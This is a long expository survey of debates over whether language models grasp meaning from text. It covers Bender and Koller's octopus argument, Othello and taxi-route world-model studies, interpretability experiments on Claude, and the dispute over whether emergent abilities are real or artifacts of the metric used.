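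Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment challenges Piantadosi and Hill's claim that relations among concepts can determine what a word refers to. Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where a liquid with a different chemical makeup, XYZ, looks and behaves exactly like water. Before modern chemistry, people on both planets would have connected "water" with rain, rivers and thirst in the same ways. Yet on Earth the word referred to H₂O, and on Twin Earth it referred to XYZ. If Putnam is right, the claim is false, though Piantadosi and Hill could fall back on their view that reference is only one optional part of meaning.

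Mandelkern and Linzen end with an imagined man named Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen that he controls with his brain. He learns to write messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would say that his words refer to things outside the chamber. That intuition may depend on Izzy being a human with wishes and on people answering his messages, and neither condition holds for a model during training on a fixed collection of text.

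Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, ask how the octopus's access to the islands differs from our access to quarks. Physicists infer quarks from numbers on a screen rather than perceiving them, and we still say that they know about quarks. Gomes and Shyam follow the philosopher Alexander Bird, who holds that any knowledge, even if inferred, can serve as evidence for more knowledge. Tycho Brahe observed the planets, Kepler inferred their elliptical orbits from his observations, and Newton used the ellipses as evidence without repeating the observations. Gomes and Shyam think the octopus might come to know about the islands too, given enough messages about enough subjects.

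The comparison shows that knowledge doesn't require direct contact. But Newton could read Kepler, while the octopus has to discover that the signals are reports before he can use them as evidence. Bender and Koller say he can't discover this. Gomes and Shyam also argue that AI systems have knowledge because people have learned about chess and protein folding from their output. But people can learn from a system's output even if the system knows nothing, as they do when they read the temperature from a thermometer.

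### What can be proved about learning meaning from text

Bender and Koller also describe a language model trained on all the Java programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The training data includes the code but not what any program does when run. They say it would be absurd to expect this model to execute a program correctly, because the code contains no information about how to do so. Critics pointed out that real code contains unit tests, lines in which a programmer states that two expressions should be equal. Bender and Koller replied that a learner could use these only if its developers had equipped it to recognize and interpret them.

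Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) formulated this exchange mathematically in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*. They gave an imaginary learner more help than any real model gets, by letting it ask whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context and always giving it the right answer. They then examined whether the learner could build representations that show which expressions are equal.

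The learner succeeds if every expression has the same value wherever it appears, as 2 + 6 does. It goes through all possible strings in a fixed order until it finds one equal to the given expression, then uses that string's position as the expression's value. Equal expressions therefore always get the same number.

If values can depend on context, the learner can fail. Merrill and colleagues constructed a set of programs that check whether n is less than M, a fixed number that the learner doesn't know and that may be infinite. To tell whether "n < M" always has the same value as "True", the learner needs to know M. If it has tried every n up to 1,000 and the check came out true each time, M could still be 1,001 or infinite. No matter how many values pass the check, the learner can't rule out a larger finite M.

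This supports Bender and Koller, but in a narrow setting. The proof requires the learner to be right every time, for numbers of any size. If n can't exceed a million, the learner can find where the check changes with about 20 well-chosen questions. A person given only the same answers would be no better at finding the number than the learner, so the obstacle is the secret number and not the lack of a body. Merrill and colleagues say they prove nothing about natural languages, although they expect those to be harder.

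A year later, William Merrill, the lead researcher on that proof, reached a more hopeful result about entailment in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022). One sentence entails another if the second is true whenever the first is. For example, "John has at least two cats" entails "John has at least one cat", but the second does not entail the first.

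They began with imaginary speakers who pick true sentences at random. After saying that John has at least two cats, such a speaker is exactly as likely to say that he has at least one as to repeat the first sentence, because both are certainly true. But after saying that John has at least one cat, the speaker is less likely to say that he has at least two than to repeat the first sentence, because John might have exactly one. So someone who has never seen a cat could work out from the probabilities of the texts which sentence entails the other.

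Real people don't talk like that, so they moved on to speakers who try to be informative and brief. For these, x entails y exactly when

p(x, y) / p(x, end) = p(y, y) / p(y, end)

Here p(x, y) is the probability of a text that begins with x and then y, and p(x, end) is the probability that the speaker says x and stops. The right side measures how likely speakers are to repeat y relative to stopping, which is low because repeating y adds no information. Suppose it equals 0.01. If the left side is also 0.01, y adds no information after x either, so x must entail y. If the left side is 0.2, y does add information, so x does not entail it.

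The theorem assumes that the probabilities are known exactly. Estimating them by counting would take about 10¹⁰ sentences for four-word sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data, and about ten million times as many for ten-word sentences. A language model could in principle estimate the probabilities that counting can't, but the formula needs the probability that someone says the same sentence twice in a row. This happens so rarely that training does little to make the model's estimate accurate. The test did work better than chance on simple models trained on an artificial language with seven utterances.

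Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, then tried a similar test on real language models and ordinary sentences. The test detected entailment well above chance across many datasets, but in the opposite direction from what the theory predicted. They traced this to the theory's assumption that speakers avoid redundancy, when in fact people are often redundant. So the models' probabilities carry information about entailment, but the 2022 proof doesn't explain why.

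These results weaken the third premise without refuting it. Entailment connects sentences to each other, so someone who knew every entailment in English would know that every coconut is a fruit but still couldn't find one on a beach. For intermediate tokens, though, entailment may be the more important part of meaning. Whether 391 follows from 340 and 51, for example, is a question of entailment. If text can teach entailment, a model could write a valid trace and still lack the link to the world that Bender and Koller care about.

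### Systems that learn from more than text

The premise that the training data contain only form was accurate for GPT-2 but is false for most of today's leading systems. Many learn from images paired with text. Developers also train models by running the code they write and rewarding them if it works, which provides the information about what code does when run that was missing from the Java example. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned from rewards for correct final answers.

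Bender and Koller said their argument doesn't apply to a model that also trains on reading-comprehension tests, because the answers specify how pieces of text relate in meaning. A reward for a correct answer similarly gives a model information beyond the form of the text. Bender and Koller also accepted that a system could learn meaning from images or other added data, to the extent that the data represent what speakers intend. How much a system gains therefore depends on the subject. A reward for solving equations may help it connect symbols to arithmetic, but won't help it recognize a coconut.

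Bender replied in 2026 that models trained on images and text may meet her definition of understanding, but only in a very thin way. Such a model can do some things the octopus couldn't, such as pick out the coconut in a photograph, but it may still have learned little about why a person is talking about coconuts. Given this concession, the dispute over current systems is about how much they understand, which no argument about text alone can settle. If the other premises hold, the original conclusion still applies to a model trained only on text.

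### "It only predicts the next token"

People often make a shorter argument: a language model only predicts the next token, so it can't understand or reason. This describes what comes out of the network and how the first stage of training works. In that stage, training adjusts the network to reduce a quantity called the loss. For each token in the training text it is

loss = −log p(correct next token)

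If the network gives 391 a probability of 0.5 after "17 × 23 =", the loss is about 0.69, and at a probability of 0.99 it falls to about 0.01. The loss depends only on the probability, so a memorized list of products and a working method of multiplication would get the same loss here. But only the method would also do well on products that were never in the training text. Training to predict can therefore favor a network that calculates, though it doesn't guarantee one.

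Gomes and Shyam argue in general terms that predicting tokens is how a model acquires language, and that this implies nothing about what the model can then do with it. They compare training to a procedure that checks whether a string belongs to a language by removing one token at a time. Bender and Koller could accept that comparison, since it concerns form. But defending the slogan also requires a reason why a system that learned by predicting text could not have learned anything else along the way. There is at least one apparent counterexample, a small network that was trained only on lists of Othello moves and seems to keep track of the board.

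Accurate prediction doesn't prove that a model understands, either, because many different internal mechanisms can produce a low loss. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick concluded in 2023 that whether a model's representations have the structure that grounding is supposed to provide is an empirical question, and that thought experiments alone won't answer it.

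## Tests of whether models represent what their words are about

According to "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", text from a language model isn't grounded in any model of the world. This is hard to test on ordinary English, because nobody has a complete description of the world to compare a network's activations with. It is easier to test on a board game, because the game's world is a few dozen squares and a short program can compute what is on each one from a list of moves.

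### A board that the network never saw

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and trapped discs change color. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the current position, which the list of moves doesn't include.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network on 20 million random legal games of Othello to predict the next move. Each game was a list of squares, such as C5 or E3. They didn't give the network the rules or tell it that there was a board, so at the start "C4" and "C5" were as unrelated as any other two tokens. After training, the network's top choice in new games was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorization can't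 explain this, because a network trained without the games that open with C5, about a quarter of all possible games, still made illegal choices only 0.02% of the time in games it had never seen.

They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong, not much better than on an untrained network. Probes with one extra layer got as few as 1.7% wrong. A more complex probe might compute the board position on its own rather than read it from the network, but the same kind of probe got about 26% wrong on an untrained network, so training had clearly made the position easier to recover from the activations.

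To find out whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues edited it. They picked a disc, adjusted the activations until the probe classified it as the opposite color, and let the network finish its prediction. If the edited board had five legal moves, they took the network's five most probable moves and counted as errors any illegal moves among them and any legal moves left out. The network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. For positions that no legal game can reach, it averaged 0.06, so it can't have been recalling a similar game from its training data.

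A year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explained why the linear probes had failed. The network records each disc as belonging to the current player or the opponent, rather than as black or white. Whether "mine" means black depends on whose turn it is, and combining the two is not a linear operation. Linear probes trained on the new labels classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 75% for black and white labels. The network could also be steered simply by adding a "mine" direction to the activations, which turned an opponent's disc into the player's own, with an average of 0.10 errors in the moves that followed.

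Nanda and colleagues also found that late in the game, the network often computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where a probe could read the whole board. It may use a shortcut for nearly full boards, where an empty square is more likely to be a legal move. But editing the network's representation of the board still changed its moves in these positions, so it seems to use both the shortcut and the representation.

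These results refute the general view that a network trained only to predict sequences can't build a model of the situation behind them. They also don't depend on a single network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board. But Othello is a favorable case because the moves determine the position completely, they are never vague or false, and the original network had 20 million games from which to learn about 64 squares.

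### Texas between Dallas and Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic looked for something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model. The individual units of such a network are hard to interpret because each responds to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute for part of the network. The substitute has many more units, called features. Only a few features are active at once, and many respond to one recognizable thing, such as Texas.

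For a given prompt, the researchers calculated how much each active feature raised or lowered later features and the score of the next token. They drew the strongest influences as a diagram called an attribution graph. Because the substitute model only approximates Claude, the graph is a hypothesis about what Claude does. They tested it by suppressing or adding features in Claude itself and checking whether the output changed as the graph predicted.

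One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Claude answered "Austin", which it could have done by associating Dallas with Austin. The graph did contain that direct link, but it also contained a two-step path. The features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". So the answer depended on an intermediate result that Claude never wrote down.

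In another case, Claude had to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it ended the second line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active before Claude wrote the first word of that line, whereas one might expect a next-token predictor to look for a rhyme only at the end. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude wrote a different line that ended in "habit". This confirms, at least for rhymes, Piantadosi and Hill's guess that large models do some planning.

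The evidence is strong for these prompts, but little can be inferred from it about how often Claude works this way. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The graphs also don't show why the network attends to some earlier tokens and not others, which may be a large part of the computation.

### Good directions from an impossible map

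A system can make legal moves almost all the time without representing anything. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect 4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. A program that picks columns at random has no information about the grid. But if the grid is 1,000 rows high, a column is hardly ever full, so more than 99% of the program's moves are legal.

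Their main experiment used the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan. They computed routes between these points and wrote each route as a list of compass directions. They trained one network on the shortest routes and another on random walks. When they gave the first network new pairs of intersections, 97% of its routes were the shortest possible. A linear probe could also read the current intersection from its activations 91% of the time. This network had learned the map, judged by the tests that the Othello research used before its editing experiments.

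The researchers then compared pairs of partial routes that reached the same intersection on the way to the same destination. The valid continuations are the same for both routes in a pair. The network trained on shortest routes accepted the same continuations after both in only 10% of cases, and the one trained on random wanderings did so in 50%. This is a strict test, since a single difference counts as a failure. But when Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by the second network's routes, it had streets running in physically impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. They also added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, and the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so the network's mistakes were not just occasional slips.

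The faulty map led to invalid routes when the researchers forced the networks to take detours. Replacing 1% of the first network's turns with random legal ones cut its share of valid routes from 99% to 69%, and replacing 10% cut it to 8%. This network was trained only on efficient routes, so it had no examples of how to recover from a wrong turn. The network trained on random wanderings still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half its turns were replaced. It was also larger and had far more training data, but a network of the same size trained on slightly varied shortest routes did as badly as the first. Varied training data therefore seems to matter more than size.

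Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello. Li and colleagues' network trained on random games passed the new tests and handled forced moves, but their network trained on human championship games failed almost at once. This limits what we can conclude from Othello about language models, because text that people write for a purpose is more like championship games than random ones.

They also tested language models on puzzles about seating three people in three chairs. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues determined the answer. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it accepted the same further clues only about a fifth of the time. This shows that a model can get every answer right while treating equivalent situations differently, though GPT-4 came out in 2023 and newer models may well do better.

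### Orbits without gravity

The taxi experiment asked whether a network is consistent at the task it learned. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether it can use what it learned for something else. Their example was the step from Kepler, who described planets' orbits as ellipses, to Newton, who explained the ellipses by a force that also explains much else:

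F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

Researchers trained a network on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted planets' positions almost perfectly in new ones. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on a planet, using the true force at 1% of the points along the orbits in our own solar system. If the network's representations had been organized around masses, distances and velocities, these examples should have been enough for it to predict the remaining forces fairly accurately. Its predictions were poor, although a simple method given those quantities did well with the same examples.

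The researchers next trained the network on forces from thousands of solar systems and had a program search for a formula that fitted its predictions. For one sample of systems, the best formula was

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

which doesn't mention distance at all. Other samples gave different formulas, equally meaningless. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network had a collection of rules of thumb and not a single law.

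But the network didn't need Newton's law to predict the orbits. The simulation left out the planets' pull on each other, so every orbit was an ellipse and Kepler's geometry was enough. A network that fits ellipses also has a model of the world, though not the one physicists prefer.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the setup Vafa and colleagues used. It divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token, so the network had to learn from scratch which bins were close together. Liu and colleagues probed the published network and found that it had learned this only roughly, so that a circular orbit came out blurred. Without accurate distances, it could hardly have learned a force law that depends on distance. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up.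 Their networks then learned to fit ellipses. They report that when they also restricted the network to the last few positions, it represented Newtonian forces, since it could no longer fit a curve to the whole orbit.

This shows that the failure was not inevitable for this kind of network. But the researchers knew which law they hoped to find. They limited the network to recent positions because in Newton's physics the next position depends only on the last two, and someone studying an unknown system wouldn't know to do that.

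Vafa and colleagues' 2025 tests also covered Othello. They took a network that already played well and trained it to write out the board. It often got discs wrong, but in ways that left the legal moves unchanged, so it seemed to keep only as much of the board as it needed to play. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' edits, which show that a network uses its internal board to choose moves, but not that it can easily use that board for another purpose.

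### Following the rules of an invented language

In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tested language models on written instructions, which are closer to ordinary language use than games, routes and orbits. They argue against what they call the strong stochastic parrot hypothesis, the claim that token co-occurrence, surface-level syntax and similar patterns of symbols can ultimately explain a model's behavior. They described invented languages to the models without giving any example sentences. The languages' rules went against the patterns of real text, so a model that relied on those patterns would get the rules wrong.

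The experiments covered GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama, and Qwen, both with and without a trace, and ran each task 50 times per model. One set of prompts listed pairs of letters that are rare in English. These pairs made up a median of 0.2% of the letter pairs in GPT-4o's output when the prompt asked for an ordinary English story, and 57% when it described them as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. Including the pairs in the prompt was therefore not enough to make GPT-4o use them often. Llama's output showed no reliable difference between the two prompts.

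In another task, the models had to add an irrelevant second verb to every verb and mark it with "-qw". Verbs that occur close together in English are usually related. But when the prompt stressed that the added verb should be unrelated, every model chose verbs less similar in meaning to the original ones.

The hardest task was to translate between two invented systems using about 17 rules. The answer consisted of digits and punctuation marks that didn't appear in the prompt. Qwen with a trace had a median similarity to the correct answer of 0.65, on a scale from 0 to 1, and was sometimes exactly right. GPT-4o was next best, with 0.06, and OLMo and Llama scored 0. Qwen without a trace, which is the same network, did no better than GPT-4o, so the trace seems to have helped a great deal here.

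This is good evidence against the idea that models only repeat familiar sequences. The researchers searched eight large collections of training text for 19 strings from their tasks and found only one, in unrelated contexts. But a defender of the parrot description could reply that training text contains plenty of ciphers, grammar exercises and invented languages, so a model could have learned to apply a stated rule without having seen these particular rules. Zimmerman and colleagues would reasonably count that as abstraction, but they concede that almost anything can be called pattern matching if the patterns can be abstract enough.

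The defender could also point out that Llama gave the weakest results. It was the only model in the study without further training to follow instructions, which makes it the closest to what Bender and colleagues described in 2021. But it still responded to the instruction about unrelated verbs, and it did better than random strings on an easier translation task.

The best reply to Zimmerman and colleagues is that the hypothesis they test isn't Bender's. She claims models manipulate form without reference to meaning, and following an unfamiliar rule about letters and verbs is still manipulating form. Zimmerman and colleagues say they are testing a claim people often take the phrase "stochastic parrot" to imply, and that they have not shown human-like understanding or reasoning.

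### What a successful probe proves

A successful probe shows only that the information is present in the network's activations. This is easy to achieve, because activations depend on the input and usually preserve much of it. A probe of the taxi network finds the right answer nearly every time, even though the network treats the same place differently depending on the route taken to it.

Edits such as flipping a disc or replacing Texas with California show that the network also uses the information. Things other than the edited representation can affect the output too, as with the shortcuts in Othello endgames and in the Dallas example.

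Neither method can show that a representation refers to anything in the real world. A panel of 64 lights could change color by the same rules as Othello discs. Lists of moves on the panel would be identical to lists of Othello moves, so a network trained on them would develop the same activations. Nothing inside the network would make those activations about a board rather than lights. The researchers make that connection when they choose the labels for their probe. Li and colleagues' main experiment didn't involve a real board, since a program generated the 20 million games.

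Claude's case is different because it learned from text written by people who knew about Texas. Whether that is enough to give its representation of Texas meaning depends on how the philosophical dispute over text and meaning is resolved. If Mandelkern and Linzen are right that reference can come from a word's history, then reference depends partly on facts outside the network, which no probe or edit could detect.

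## Abilities that appear with scale, and whether the jumps are real

Companies have improved language models largely by making them bigger and training them on more text. In 2022 a group of researchers claimed that this growth sometimes adds abilities that smaller models lack altogether. If they were right, we can infer little about larger models from GPT-2's failure to add three and five, and testing small models can't settle whether language models reason.

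### The 2022 definition and its curves

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They measure scale mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. They conclude that extending the trend from smaller models would not have predicted such an ability. Jason Wei also led the study of chain-of-thought prompting described earlier.

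As compute grows, scores on an emergent ability typically stay near zero, or near the level of guessing, and then rise well above that level. One example is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models got almost nothing right until they reached 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10²² operations. Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion parameters. On MMLU, an exam with four-choice questions in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer scored about as well as guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

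Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, shows how performance that stays flat as models grow can mislead. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing. OpenAI's researchers named the model's architecture and its training on next-token prediction as possible reasons, and suggested trying a model that reads text in both directions. Google then trained PaLM, which has the same basic design, with about eight times the compute, and PaLM did better than guessing.

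Wei and colleagues also sorted the tasks in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and classed about a third as emergent. Tasks that involve logical or causal reasoning were not especially likely to be emergent, and mathematical tasks were less likely than most. So even if the jumps are real, a jump is not a sign that a task requires reasoning.

The word "emergent" comes from an older discussion in other sciences. Wei and colleagues trace their 2022 definition to "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson, who argued that large systems can have properties that we could not predict even from a precise understanding of their parts. *Emergence* (McKenzie, 2025) gives the example of gold, which is shiny although a single gold atom is not. The 2022 definition instead compares the scores of smaller and larger models, which differ from a whole and its parts because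 a model with 100 million parameters is not a part of a model with 100 billion.

### Chain of thought no longer needs a large model

Wei and colleagues also call a technique emergent if it has no effect on performance, or lowers it, until a model is large enough. One of their examples was chain-of-thought prompting, which helped LaMDA models solve math word problems only at 68 billion parameters or more.

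The examples listed in "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" suggest that training matters as well as size. GPT-3 needed 175 billion parameters to add four- and five-digit numbers from a few examples in the prompt. But when Nye and colleagues trained models to write their steps on a scratchpad, the steps began to help with eight-digit addition at about 40 million parameters. The comparison isn't quite fair, because these models had trained on addition and GPT-3 had only seen a few examples. Still, a more than 4,000-fold difference in size is hard to reconcile with the idea that written steps only help large models.

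Developers now routinely train small models on reasoning traces. DeepSeek trained several on traces from its R1 model. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved about 29% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, more than twice GPT-4o's score. Alibaba had already trained its base model heavily on mathematics, so the result isn't due to the traces alone.

The 2022 finding therefore holds only for models of that time, which had not been trained to write traces. They needed tens of billions of parameters before a prompt alone could get useful traces from them. Smaller models can also benefit from intermediate tokens, but it may still take a large model to produce good traces to train them on, since DeepSeek's small models learned from the output of a much larger one.

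Wei and colleagues wrote that better data or training methods might let smaller models gain an ability. In one of their examples, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters scored better than chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks where the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models did not, although it was smaller and took less compute to train.

### How a smooth improvement can look like a jump

A score can also jump because of how researchers calculate it. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many reported jumps came from the choice of metric, while the models themselves improved smoothly.

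They begin with scaling laws, the finding that a model's loss falls smoothly and predictably as it grows. For illustration, they assume

loss per token = (N / c)^α

where N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α is a negative one. Since the loss is −log p, the probability of the correct token is

p = exp(−(N / c)^α)

This rises smoothly toward 1 as N grows. Now suppose an answer has L tokens and counts as correct only if all of them are right. If each token is right or wrong independently of the others, the probability of a correct answer is

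accuracy = p^L

For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

| Probability that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Probability that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, while the share of perfect answers starts near zero and then rises sharply. A small test makes the effect stronger. At p = 0.5, the model gets half the tokens right but only about one full answer in a thousand, so it has a 91% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions. That score would suggest that the model can't do the task at all.

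Multiple-choice tests usually give a model a score of 1 on a question if it assigns the correct option the highest probability and 0 if it doesn't. With two options, a model that raises the probability of the correct one from 0.49 to 0.51 has barely changed, but its score on that question goes from 0 to 1. If this happens on many questions at about the same model size, the average score jumps.

Tokens aren't really independent, since a model that forgets to carry a 1 may get several digits wrong at once. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and use the formula only to show that the published curves could arise without any sudden change in the models.

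### Tests of the metric objection

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their explanation on GPT-3, having four sizes of the model multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they counted only exact answers as correct, accuracy jumped with model size for answers of four or five digits. They then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to get the correct answer, and the scores improved smoothly with model size. When they went back to exact answers but used many more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer, as the formula predicts.

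This is strong evidence about arithmetic, the most famous example of an emergent ability. Four model sizes are not many for judging whether a curve is smooth, but the results on answer length support the same explanation and don't depend on the curve's shape.

Most of the models tested on BIG-Bench were private, which limited the analysis in "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" The paper found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities on Wei's list appeared under just two metrics, exact match and the all-or-nothing score for multiple choice. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks used those metrics. The paper's check on LaMDA is more direct, because LaMDA's outputs were public. On tasks where LaMDA's multiple-choice score jumped, the jumps disappeared when the same outputs were rescored with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's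 probabilities are from the truth.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also warns that with so many combinations of task, metric and model family, a few will show a jump by chance. It puts the number of combinations at about a million, but its own figures (220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 families) multiply to about 90,000, which is still enough to produce some jumps by chance.

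Finally, the researchers created jumps on purpose in image-processing networks, where to their knowledge nobody had reported any. One group of networks compressed and rebuilt photographs, and their error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers instead counted the images whose error was below a fixed cutoff, the networks seemed to gain the ability suddenly. They got a similar result with handwritten characters by giving credit only when a network classified every character in a sequence correctly. These experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but not that it created any particular jump in a language model.

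Wei and colleagues had already found that on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss improved even among small models whose accuracy was flat. They still doubted that the metric fully explained the jumps, because three tasks that required a written answer showed jumps even under metrics that give partial credit, such as BLEU and ROUGE. Their objection is weaker because partial credit does not make a metric smooth. BLEU compares short runs of words with a reference answer, and a text that shares no run of four words with the reference scores zero. In simulations, Schaeffer and colleagues found that small increases in the error rate make both BLEU and a version of ROUGE drop sharply.

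Schaeffer and colleagues don't claim that language models can't have emergent abilities, only that some of the reported ones appear to be mirages.

### When only the exact answer counts

The most common reply is that people usually want the right answer. If a model gives 381 for 17 × 23, only one digit is wrong, but the result is useless to someone who needs the product. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether an ability that jumps under an all-or-nothing metric but improves smoothly under a finer one should still count as emergent. That depends on what the measurement is for. An accountant has good reason to care about exact answers, while someone forecasting the next model's score should track the probability of each token, which changes less abruptly.

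Long traces strengthen this reply. If a solution takes ten steps and one error ruins it, then p^10 describes the task as well as the metric. The table above applies with "step" in place of "token", so a model that improves from 80% to 95% reliable per step goes from solving about a tenth of such problems to more than half. This greatly changes what people can use the model for, even though nothing inside it changes suddenly. A model that notices and corrects its mistakes can do better than the formula predicts.

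The same arithmetic might explain why chain-of-thought prompting harmed small models. Suppose a model gets 40% of problems right when it answers directly, and a written solution takes five steps. If each step is right 80% of the time, the written solution succeeds 33% of the time, so the model does better without it. If each step is right 95% of the time, the written solution succeeds 77% of the time. Somewhere in between, the technique would seem to start helping suddenly, even though the steps had been getting better all along. This is only a possible explanation. Wei and colleagues point out that a jump in final answers does not explain why the quality of the intermediate steps should suddenly rise above chance, and marking the final answer only right or wrong can't show whether it does.

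### Jumps that remain when researchers plot against loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found jumps that are harder to attribute to the metric. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mix of English and Chinese text, tested them repeatedly during training, and plotted each score against the model's training loss at that point instead of its size.

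Models with the same loss scored about the same, whether they were small models trained on a lot of text or large ones trained on less. On eight of the twelve test sets, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a similar exam in Chinese, the GSM8K word problems and a Chinese translation of them), scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and only then began to rise.

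If an ability begins at a fixed loss, it will also seem to begin at a fixed size. For a given amount of training text, scaling laws relate the loss to the number of parameters N by

loss = L∞ + (N₀ / N)^β

where L∞ is the part of the loss that no increase in size removes, and N₀ and β are positive constants. If the ability begins when the loss drops below a threshold η, then it begins at

N = N₀ (η − L∞)^(−1/β)

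A smaller model trained on more text can reach the same loss as a larger one. This would explain how an ability that once seemed to require a huge model could later appear in a smaller one.

On the two exams, Du and colleagues also tried continuous metrics. The probability that the models gave to the correct option stayed at chance until the same loss threshold and then rose. The Brier score improved earlier, but they argue that it can improve without any gain in ability. Suppose two models ignore the question, and one always gives option A a probability of 1 while the other gives each of the four options 0.25. If the correct answers are spread evenly over the four letters, the first model gets an average Brier score of 1.5 and the second gets 0.75, where lower is better. The second model scores better only because it spreads its probability evenly. Only a score below 0.75 shows that a model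 can distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and the models scored below 0.75 only after passing the loss threshold.

This is a good reply to the LaMDA result. Du and colleagues suspect that only the largest model beat chance on the four tasks for which Schaeffer and colleagues plotted Brier scores. But they had to guess how the scores were normalized, so the point is uncertain.

Their evidence also has gaps. They tried continuous metrics on the exams but not on the word problems, which they scored only by exact match, so the metric objection may still apply to the tests closest to reasoning. The value 2.2 has no meaning outside their experiment, because the loss depends on the training text and on how the tokenizer splits it. And scores start to climb gradually at that value, rather than leaping from failure to success.

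### Training runs that differ only by chance

A scaling curve usually has one trained model at each size. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can mislead, because the result of training depends partly on chance. The network starts with random parameters and sees the training examples in random order. A number called the seed determines both, so researchers can repeat a training run changing only the seed.

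Zhao and colleagues trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using hundreds of random seeds for each network size. At many sizes, the results formed two clusters, one of networks that had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and one of networks that had not. The share that succeeded rose gradually with network size.

Suppose a successful training run produces a network that scores 90%, a failed run produces one that scores 0%, and 10%, 50% and 90% of runs succeed at three increasing network sizes. The average score rises smoothly from 9% to 45% to 81%, though no network scores near 45%. Someone who trained one network at each size would most likely see 0%, then either 0% or 90%, then 90%, and would report an emergent ability. Zhao and colleagues used different random seeds and got both abrupt and nearly straight curves on the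 same task.

The two clusters remained when the researchers used a continuous metric, the highest loss on any single token of each answer. This is a smooth counterpart of requiring every token to be right. They conclude that Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation, the choice of metric, can't account for all jumps. But they also disagree that, to have an ability, a model must be as large as the one in which it was first observed. Some three-layer networks could already add numbers longer than those they had trained on, well below the size at which most runs succeeded. One-layer networks never could, however wide they were, even though they were perfect on the lengths they had trained on.

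Repeating this on large models would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took two small versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and replaced part of the last layers with random numbers. They then continued training on mixtures of news text and exam questions like those in MMLU, using 80 seeds per mixture. When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the 0.5-billion-parameter models scored almost zero. At 10%, they split into two groups, one near zero and the other at or above the 25% expected from guessing. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached at least 25% with every seed.

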